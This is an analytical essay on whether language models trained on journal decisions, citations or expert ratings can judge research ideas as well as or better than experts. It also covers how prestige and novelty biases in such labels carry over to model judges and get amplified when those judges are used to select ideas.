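Citations take years to accumulate, and they depend on where a paper appeared and who wrote it. For these reasons, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, prefer to train on publication decisions, which come earlier. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight disciplines, from psychology to public administration, into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave the question, motivation, approach and claimed contribution, but left out the results, authors and journal.

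The evaluator reads a pitch and outputs the name of one tier. Training minimizes $-\log P(\text{correct tier} \mid \text{pitch})$ over 2,000 to 5,600 examples per discipline, with no written reasoning. Training the smallest model took about an hour on one graphics processor. The best evaluators' accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% by chance.

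Gong and colleagues recruited human judges only in management, for a test of 120 pitches.

| Who chose the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| One junior researcher, average | 31.7% |
| One editor or editorial board member, average | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
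| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The frontier models date from March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which the team added in May, did no better (27.1%). The editors' vote is weaker than it sounds, because each of the 48 editors rated only eight pitches, so a typical pitch had about three votes. The 41.6% also leaves out 31 pitches on which the vote was tied.

The trained models were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. The 10% of predictions they were most confident about were right 94.6% of the time, on average across the eight disciplines. The editors' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right.

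The simple training method worked better than reinforcement learning with written reasoning. When Gong and colleagues tried the latter, much as Tong and colleagues did, the model reached only 40.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is tacit and gets worse when a model has to spell it out. That explanation is hard to generalize, because Tong and colleagues succeeded with reasoning on a different task, choosing between two papers rather than placing them on a scale.

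### What it means to beat the editors

In the survey, the panel of editors rated the quality of each idea rather than predicting which journal had published it. Gong and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the article, so an editor who thought a top journal had published a dull idea was marked wrong. The panel also saw only a one-paragraph pitch, while the journal's own editors and referees had read the whole paper, including its results. The panel's score therefore depends partly on how much of a journal's decision about a finished paper can be inferred from the pitch.

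The four-tier scale made the task even harder. The editors agreed somewhat on which ideas were better (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31), but they hardly agreed on which tier each idea belonged to (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance). The trained models had 4,479 examples of how the field separates the tiers. The frontier models had none, so they used the scale poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier.

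The frontier models did much better at comparing two pitches directly. Without training on journal tiers, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast picked the pitch from the higher tier 74% to 79% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on those tiers got 84.3%. That put it less than 6 points ahead of the best of the three, whereas it had beaten the frontier average by 24 points on the four-tier test. Training seems to have taught the model more about where the boundaries between tiers fall than about which idea is better. The editors did not take this pairwise test, which would have been a fairer comparison.

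A model might also predict the journal's tier without judging the idea. The psychology list, for example, included journals that mainly publish reviews of existing research, and the sociology list included tourism and hospitality journals. A model could learn to recognise a review article or a hotel study and name a likely tier. Gong and colleagues also ran checks without these journals. They argue that surface cues can't explain the results, because if they did, untrained models would have done better than chance. This argument is weak because an untrained model doesn't know which cues go with which tier.

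Shortening the pitches to 40–60 words gives better evidence of what the models learned. The trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had probably learned something about the research questions themselves. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it relied on details of the longer text.

Journals' standards also change over time, and they had become more selective since the period covered by the older training data. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles and rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional. The same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. A developer who uses journal tiers as a reward would have to keep retraining the judge.

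Matching the journals' decisions may be exactly what a user wants for sorting submissions. The result is limited evidence of research taste, because it shows only that a model can predict a field's past selections better than a few of its editors can from the same paragraph.

### Journals and citations reward different things

Ning Li, one of the three researchers behind the journal study, later compared the two kinds of verdict in *Merit or networks?* (Li, 2026). Li applied a journal-trained evaluator to 6,208 economics working papers from 2010 to 2015 and looked up what became of them. Li also used a separate rubric to score each paper's execution, including its methods, robustness checks and writing.

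The idea score predicted publication in top journals well. Of the papers in the top 1% by score, 57.1% appeared in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 5.8% of the papers in the bottom half. The score predicted citations much less well. A one-standard-deviation increase in the idea score was associated with about 13% more citations, compared with about 83% more for the execution score. (These percentages are converted from Li's coefficients of 0.123 and 0.602 for the logarithm of citations.)

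Execution was also the largest measured influence on whether a paper reached a leading journal, and well-connected authors did better than others with the same idea score. Together, the measured inputs explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Li's result can be reconciled with the 88.5% that Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge reached on review scores if the best and worst submissions to a conference differ in almost every respect. Any sensible measure would then separate them, and citations and reviewers could agree about the extremes while disagreeing about most papers.

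### Why TastyBench found the models weak

*TastyBench*, from December 2025, also tested whether models can predict citations, but found nearly the opposite of what Tong and colleagues did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting which of its 38 papers would gain citations fastest. Their lack of special training for the task can't fully explain this, since models without such training did well on Tong and colleagues' pairs.

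The choice of papers probably matters most. The TastyBench team started with papers from a single quarter that already had at least 20 citations, then kept only those proposing improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. The remaining papers were all moderately successful and had similar aims. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, kept only pairs with a large gap for their main test.

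The models also read different texts. Tong and colleagues' judge sees the original abstract, including whatever results the researchers chose to highlight. In *TastyBench*, the models first saw only a short statement of the core idea. For some papers, they were then given a longer summary of the methods with the results removed, which didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.525. Those sections often discuss results, so the TastyBench team treated 0.525 as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste. The ranking covered at most 38 papers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.72.

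Correlation and the percentage of correctly ordered pairs are different measures, but *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting scientific developments, helps to connect them. Its task is to predict a paper's citation count after 12 months, without selecting pairs of papers whose counts are far apart. The best method reached a rank correlation of 0.53, but its errors were large because a few papers receive a huge share of all citations.

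Suppose that we convert predictions and citations to a bell-curve scale. A rank correlation of 0.53 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation $r$ of about 0.55. For two papers whose citations are $d$ standard deviations apart on that scale, the probability of ordering them correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same predictor would then score very differently depending on which pairs the test contains:

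| Gap between the two papers | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 59% |
| 1 standard deviation | 68% |
| 2 standard deviations | 82% |
| 3 standard deviations | 92% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 68% |

An accuracy above 80% on widely separated pairs and a correlation of about 0.5 across a whole set of papers can describe the same level of skill. A judge with that skill is right only about six times in ten on close pairs, which are near the top of the table. Real citation counts won't fit the formula exactly, and Tong and colleagues' scores are somewhat harder to reach because they require the judge to be right in both orders.

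## Whether a model trained on expert judgments can exceed the experts

The judges in the last two sections learned from different verdicts, but training rewarded all of them for reproducing people's decisions. It therefore seems that such a judge can at best equal the people it learned from.

Let $V$ be an idea's true value and $L$ the label an expert gives it. Training adjusts a model $f$ so that $f(x)$ is as close as possible to $L$ over many ideas $x$. The loss does not include $V$, so if the experts underrate an idea, it penalizes a model that rates the idea correctly but not one that makes the same mistake as the experts. By this ceiling argument, a perfectly trained model judges ideas as well as the experts and no better.

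The premises are right, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. With enough data and a squared-error loss, the best $f$ predicts the average label for ideas with a given description, $\mathbb{E}[L \mid x]$, rather than any one expert's label. This average can be closer to $V$ than the individual labels are. Real models also fit their labels imperfectly, and the part they miss may be mostly error.

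All of this assumes that something other than the expert's opinion, such as an experiment, determines $V$. Under TIGER's definition of taste, no model could exceed the researcher.

### Averaging out independent mistakes

Suppose that $n$ judges each pick the better of two ideas with probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

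With $p = 0.6$ and three judges, the probability that the majority is right is $0.6^3 + 3(0.6^2)(0.4) = 64.8\%$. With 25 judges it is about 85%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. If $p$ is below 50%, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. For example, when 25 judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

A judge trained on many experts' choices can get this benefit even if no two experts saw the same pair, because it learns from their choices between similar ideas. Its Bradley-Terry scores for ideas A and B give an estimate of the share of experts who would prefer A, so picking the higher-scoring idea amounts to predicting the majority vote. Gu and colleagues lose this benefit because they fit a separate reward model to each researcher. Researchers in TASTE agreed only weakly, which suggests there is a lot of individual variation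 to average out.

Large panels gain less from majority voting when their experts' errors are not independent. For example, experts might be right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 20% of the time on the rest, because they share a misconception. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, and three of them produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, as before. But twenty-five reach only 79%, and no panel can exceed 80%, because adding experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading pairs. Testing experts one at a time would not distinguish this panel from one whose errors are independent.

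### A model of a judge can beat the judge

A model trained on a single expert's judgments can also exceed that expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then compared both the clinicians' ratings and the equations' predictions with those diagnoses.

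| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.33 |
| The 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model beat the clinician it was built from in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat the clinicians 72% of the time. The models do better because people apply their own rules inconsistently. People get tired or distracted and rate the same profile differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same answer. Replacing a judge with a model of the judge is called judgmental bootstrapping.

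The lens model equation, which psychologists use to break a judge's accuracy into parts, shows when this works:

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. $R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and $R_s$ how well a linear formula predicts the judge. $G$ is the correlation between those two formulas' predictions, so it measures how well the judge weighs the evidence. $C$ covers any valid insight that the linear formulas miss. The model of the judge has accuracy $G R_e$. It gains accuracy by dropping the factor $R_s$, which is below 1, but loses the term with $C$. For Goldberg's typical clinician, $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The model's accuracy is $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. The clinician gets $0.24$ from the first term and about $0.05$ from the second, close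 to the observed 0.28.

Averaging the clinicians' judgments improved accuracy more than modelling one clinician did. Modelling the average added nothing, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The average still fell well short of 0.46. $G$ was only 0.72 for the group, so the clinicians were collectively giving the test scores the wrong weights. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a model will reproduce any misconceptions its judges share. The most accurate individual model reached 0.43, but Goldberg could find no reliable way to identify it without the diagnoses.

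Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a similar result from graduate admissions in 1971. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, though this figure is based on only 23 students. The ratings of a model of the committee correlated 0.25. But standardizing the three inputs and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48, and random positive weights gave 0.39 on average. Across five such studies, random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges. So the models' success doesn't show that they had captured the experts' skill at weighing evidence. According to Dawes, the experts' contribution was knowing which variables to look at and whether each one counted for or against a candidate.

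Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of their judgments. (The published 2008 version has 249 tasks.) They calculated the models' accuracy as $G R_e$ from each study's reported statistics, and point out that a proper test would use new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* puts the models' average gain over people at 0.07, or 0.23 after correcting for measurement problems. In business decisions, the uncorrected figure is slightly negative. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found larger gains where the standard of accuracy was objective.

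This method seems fairly poorly suited to research ideas. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the gain shrinks when judges are experienced, when they have to infer the relevant features themselves, and when they have valid insights that a linear formula can't express. All three conditions probably hold for a researcher reading a proposal. A neural network could keep some of those insights because it isn't restricted to linear rules, but a network flexible enough to do that can also memorize the inconsistencies in a small set of labels. Language models aren't automatically consistent either, since the smallest untrained judge that Tong and colleagues tested showed position bias.

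### Transcendence in generative models

An ideator writes proposals instead of scoring them, so it needs a slightly different analysis. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies generative models that imitate a mixture of experts. It defines "transcendence" as the model earning a higher average reward than the best of those experts.

Their first result supports the ceiling argument. If each expert is equally likely to have labelled any given input, a perfect imitator's outputs follow the average of the experts' probability distributions. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

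A model trained on expert judgments can exceed the experts if the way it chooses its output is changed after training. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that experts choose a good move 40% of the time and each of two blunders 30% of the time. A model that samples at $\tau = 1$ also plays the good move 40% of the time. This rises to 47% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 90% at $\tau = 0.1$, and it approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero. Low-temperature sampling is in effect a vote among the experts, so it works only if the best option is the most popular one.

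Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the players it learns from. They trained models with 50 million parameters on move records of human games, excluding players above a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions in which a weak player might blunder.

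The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, the moves of the players rated up to 1500 were less varied than those of the weaker groups. If the suggestion is right, 2000-rated players largely differ in knowing something that 1500-rated players as a group don't, so a vote among the 1500-rated players won't supply it. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result concerns the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

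*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the texts of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because the simulation assigned wrong beliefs at random, so for a typical fact about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 were spread across many different falsehoods. The result would not carry over to a choice between two research ideas, which has only one wrong answer, because most experts would choose that answer if they were right only 20% of the time.

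Abreu and colleagues also describe two kinds of transcendence that don't depend on voting:

- In skill selection, experts contribute more data on the topics they know well, so the model hears mostly from the right people on each topic. Peer review works partly this way, since editors try to find reviewers from the paper's own field. TIGER's two researchers rated every idea in every field, so their reward models can't benefit.
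- In skill generalization, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. For research taste, this might mean noticing that a technique one group trusts would solve a problem that only another group understands.

The second could in principle take a model beyond the whole panel's opinion. Abreu and colleagues tested it by asking a model to combine two facts in simple ways, after removing the experts' errors. But judging whether a new research direction will work requires a much longer chain of inference from much less reliable premises.

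### Strong students with weak teachers

A large language model has already learned a great deal before it sees any expert labels. It may know things about an idea that the expert doesn't, and the labels may mainly tell it which of its existing abilities to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this possibility at OpenAI, with a small model standing in for the human expert. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find out what it was capable of, and then calculated the performance gap recovered:

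$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. However, the method did poorly at training a reward model on ChatGPT preference data, which is the closest of their three tasks to judging research ideas. The models are now old, but the problem is still in use, and Anthropic later gave it to an automated researcher. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct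 labels, and proposes that the student learn which of the teacher's labels are reliable.

Why would a student trained to copy its teacher end up more accurate? One explanation takes the form of an inequality, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

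Misfit is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training, and $\epsilon$ is a small correction. If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most about 0.20. The student can represent only certain patterns, and training finds the one closest to the teacher's labels. If the truth is among those patterns, whatever the student fails to copy must be the teacher's error. Without that assumption, the student could disagree with its teacher by being wrong in a new way. Other theories, described in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), rely on stronger regularization or on stopping training before the student absorbs the teacher's errors.

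These explanations suggest that a model trained on experts' research taste could still inherit their shared biases. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A language model would struggle to represent an expert's bad mood, because nothing in a proposal's text predicts it, but it can easily represent a general fondness for elegant theory, because elegance is visible in the text. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern that the students in their experiment had little reason to have learned how a small model errs, whereas future models will be very familiar with how people think. A model trained on thousands of peer reviews can already predict what reviewers like, so it may learn to copy them more easily than it learns which ideas are good.

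New ideas also differ from the ideas that experts have already labelled. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the test data differed from the training data, the strong model often did worse than its weak teachers. Their remedy, which learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on such data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This should help if the student is less confident where the bias misleads it. I would not count on that for biases found throughout the scientific literature, since the student learned from that literature too.

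### The bias that remains

A small model makes it possible to compare these mechanisms. Let expert $i$'s score for an idea be

$$S_i = V + B + N_i$$

where $V$ is the true value, $B$ is a shared bias that every expert has about this idea, and $N_i$ is the expert's private noise. Assume that the three are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 2. The correlation between the average of $n$ experts and the true value is then

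$$r_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5 + 2/n}}$$

The last column below converts this into the probability of ranking two randomly chosen ideas correctly, assuming bell-curve distributions.

| Number of experts averaged | Correlation with true value | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 80% |
| No limit | 0.82 | 80% |

A model that imitated the pooled labels perfectly would reach 0.82, far better than the single expert's 0.53, so the simple version of the ceiling argument fails. The experts' shared bias still sets a ceiling, and pooling ten experts already captures most of the available gain.

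Modelling one expert removes less noise than averaging many. Private noise includes both day-to-day inconsistency and stable personal leanings, and a model of one person keeps the leanings. If inconsistency and leanings each account for half of the private noise, a perfect model of one expert reaches $1/\sqrt{2.5} = 0.63$. Low-temperature sampling is a form of voting, so it has the same limit as averaging, 0.82. Only a student that has knowledge from other sources, or that happens to be unable to represent the bias, can exceed that limit.

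The variances here are invented, and expert ratings alone can't supply the real ones. Comparing experts with each other would show that their shared variance is 1.5 and their private variance is 2, but not how much of the 1.5 is truth and how much is bias. A large enough panel would be perfect if all of it were truth, but the limit would be 0.58 if only 0.5 of it were. The ratings would look the same in both cases, so strong agreement between two large panels wouldn't rule out a large shared bias. Separating truth from shared bias requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions.

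### Choosing from ten ideas or a thousand

Even a judge with no more than an expert's accuracy could produce better ideas than the expert, because it can read many more candidates. If candidates' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge whose scores correlate $r$ with true value picks its favourite of $N$, the expected true value of the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] = r \, m_N$$

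where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Judge | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert ($r = 0.53$) | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Average of ten experts ($r = 0.77$) | 1.18 | 1.92 | 2.49 |
| Unlimited panel ($r = 0.82$) | 1.26 | 2.05 | 2.65 |
| Perfect judge ($r = 1$) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

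A model that judges ideas only as accurately as an expert can still propose better ones by screening more candidates. An expert who thinks of ten ideas and pursues the favourite can expect a value of 0.82. A model with the same accuracy that screens a thousand can expect 1.73, which is more than a perfect judge could get from ten.

The calculation makes three assumptions that favor the machine. First, it assumes that the machine's candidates are as good on average as the expert's. If they average one standard deviation worse, the machine's result falls to 0.73, below the expert's. Second, it treats the thousand candidates as independent. If they are twenty ideas in fifty wordings each, the machine's expected value is only about 1.0. Third, it assumes that the judge stays equally accurate among the unusual ideas at the top of its list, although selecting ideas by a biased score favors those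 that the bias overrates.

The one test described so far is discouraging. In TIGER, keeping the best-scored of eight ideas produced no improvement, though the eight candidates came from one small model and may have been too similar for the choice to matter.

### How far this applies to research taste

Current general-purpose models still predict expert judgments too poorly for shared bias to be their main limitation. Chen and colleagues compared 14 language-model judges with researchers' votes, and most scored in the low to mid 60s. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three models with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on any quality, and the models tended to give every idea a moderately favourable score. In the invented example above, two experts correlate at 0.43 with each other, and a perfect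 predictor of the consensus would correlate at 0.65 with one expert. The three models date from 2025 and were not trained on these ratings, whereas Gong and colleagues' trained models matched journals' decisions better than a few editors did. There still seems to be a lot to gain from imitating experts better before the limits of imitation matter.

The taste-training studies described so far don't show whether those gains would produce better research. To test this directly, researchers could ask experts to predict the results of ideas that someone has already carried out, train a model only on the experts' opinions, and see whether the model's predictions are better than theirs. Goldberg could do this because every patient had a diagnosis to check the predictions against.

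Without such a test, the case for exceeding experts rests on assumptions from other fields. Researchers' private errors may be less independent than those of the simulated experts, since people in one field learn from the same teachers and read the same papers. The weak-to-strong results apply only if the student model has already learned, in some form, which ideas work. That is plausible for mainstream techniques tested in thousands of papers, but less so for failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish. A model trained mostly on reports of successes may also have learned the field's bias toward optimism.

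## Consensus and prestige bias, and what optimization does to them

Averaging experts' judgments does not remove a bias they share, and a model that imitates them learns it. Studies of peer review show such biases, some of them large. A bias does more damage in a training reward than in a prediction, because an ideator trained on a biased judge's scores learns to produce the ideas that the judge overrates.

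### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name affects reviewers. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, and the team varied which name they saw. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, since the name couldn't influence who agreed to review.

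| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

If reviewers' impressions of the paper follow a bell curve and all reviewers reject below the same threshold, Smith's name raised the average impression by about 0.7 standard deviations and Inoua's lowered it by about 0.4. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the information as newer and the conclusions as better supported, although the text was identical.

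This was one paper in one field, with an unusually famous author. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that the size and consistency of prestige bias vary across fields and methods. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua as the author were also milder. With this self-selection included, the difference between naming Inoua and naming no author was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

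Journals and conferences can hide authors' names from reviewers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see the names. The conferences chose their own policies, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. Anonymity works less well when it is optional. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged anonymity, and found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to choose it. Reviewers can therefore take a missing name as a sign that the author is not well known.

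Developers can easily hide names from a judge, but they can't hide them from the people who have already produced its labels. Let a paper's label be $L = V + P$, where $V$ is its true value and $P$ is a bonus for prestige. A judge that reads only the text $t$ learns

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid t] = \mathbb{E}[V \mid t] + \mathbb{E}[P \mid t]$$

The last term is the same for every paper only if the text gives no hint of the authors' prestige. Fashionable topics and experiments that need a lot of computing power both give such hints.

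Matched pairs remove more of the bias. If both papers have the same author, $P$ is the same for both and cancels when the judge compares them. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on such pairs, and it still improved with training. Training on matched pairs would reduce the effect of prestige on the judge itself, but it would leave much less data and would not remove a bias against certain kinds of content.

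### A discount for novel ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied such a bias in a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

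To measure novelty, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. With controls for topic, length and the applicant's publication record, the expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

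The study randomized assignment but not novelty, and Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that novel proposals have worse prospects on average. Their estimate uses the 689 evaluations for which the controls were available. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), perceived feasibility explains only a minority of the penalty.

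Citations show a similar discount, but it fades with time. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed about a million research articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, with more weight for journals from distant fields. Only 11% of articles had any such combination. Compared with similar articles that had none, the most novel 1% in each field

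- had 40% higher odds of ending up among the top 1% most cited,
- were less likely to be among the top cited in their first three years, and more likely from the fourth year onward,
- appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of average citations) 18% lower.

Moderately novel articles took even longer, at least nine years, to gain a clear advantage. The success of the highly novel articles also came mostly from citations in other fields.

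Training labels can inherit the bias against novel work. *TastyBench* ranked papers by their first 15 months of citations, well within the period in which Wang and colleagues found novel work at a disadvantage. Labels based on journal tiers have the same problem from the start, and time doesn't correct it because the journal's decision never changes. A developer could avoid this bias in citations by training only on papers at least ten years old, but the resulting AI judge would learn what mattered a decade ago, which in machine learning is before the current generation of language models.

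Not all studies find the discount. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined submissions to 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations had little connection with novelty. In physics, reviewers somewhat preferred papers that were both novel and conventional, combining unusual sources with familiar ones. Novel papers also received slightly more citations after one year. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured the chance of being among the very most cited papers, not typical citation counts. Journal reviewers also see finished results, which may reassure them about an unfamiliar idea. Boudreau's evaluators saw only proposals, which are closer to what a judge of research ideas sees.

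### Language models as reviewers

Language models that review papers also respond to prestige. *When AI reviews science* (2026) gave two models identical papers and added a sentence to their instructions attributing the paper to either a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". The favourable sentence raised the average rating by 0.25 points, while the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.72. Huber's reviewers, by contrast, rewarded fame more than they penalised obscurity.

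A sentence in the instructions is much more prominent than an address under a title, and a model may take it as a request to consider the institution. But tests with different designs also suggest a bias toward prestigious institutions. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Howell and colleagues that varied several facts about authors in simulated peer review. Of these, affiliation had the largest effect, and manuscripts from low-prestige institutions were clearly more likely to be rejected.

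It is less clear whether models also favor ideas that fit the consensus. The best evidence so far is indirect. The models tested on TASTE seemed to give novelty less weight than the researchers did, so a developer who uses a general-purpose model as a judge could undervalue novel ideas in a way the researchers didn't.

Writing style can also bias a judge. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) cites a study by Lepp and Smith, which found that ICLR reviewers criticized the writing more harshly when authors worked in countries where English is less widely spoken. Rewriting every idea in neutral language should remove much of this bias and stop an ideator from earning rewards through confident prose. When Gu and colleagues removed this step from TIGER, the ideas got slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Neutral rewriting can't remove a bias against novel ideas,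 because an unfamiliar idea is still unfamiliar in plain words. The rewriting model could even make matters worse by replacing an unusual concept with the nearest standard one.

### Why selection amplifies a bias

A judge that reproduces the average opinion of the unlimited panel in the earlier example would give an idea the score $S = V + B$. The true value $V$ has a variance of 1, the shared bias $B$ has a variance of 0.5, and both are centred on zero.

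A developer generates 1,000 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's expected score is $3.24 \times \sqrt{1.5} = 3.97$. Value and bias contribute to this in proportion to their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} \times 3.97 = 2.65, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B \mid S] = \frac{0.5}{1 + 0.5} \times 3.97 = 1.32$$

The average bias over all 1,000 ideas is zero, but the judge overrates the top-rated idea by 1.32. Selection favours good ideas and overrated ones, and the top-rated idea is usually both.

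The judge is also less accurate among the top-scoring ideas, where the developer most needs accuracy. The correlation between score and true value is 0.82 among all ideas but only 0.40 among the top 1% by score. The top ideas all have similar scores, so the remaining differences in value are mostly ones the judge can't detect. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary ideas is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge can choose among the best ones.

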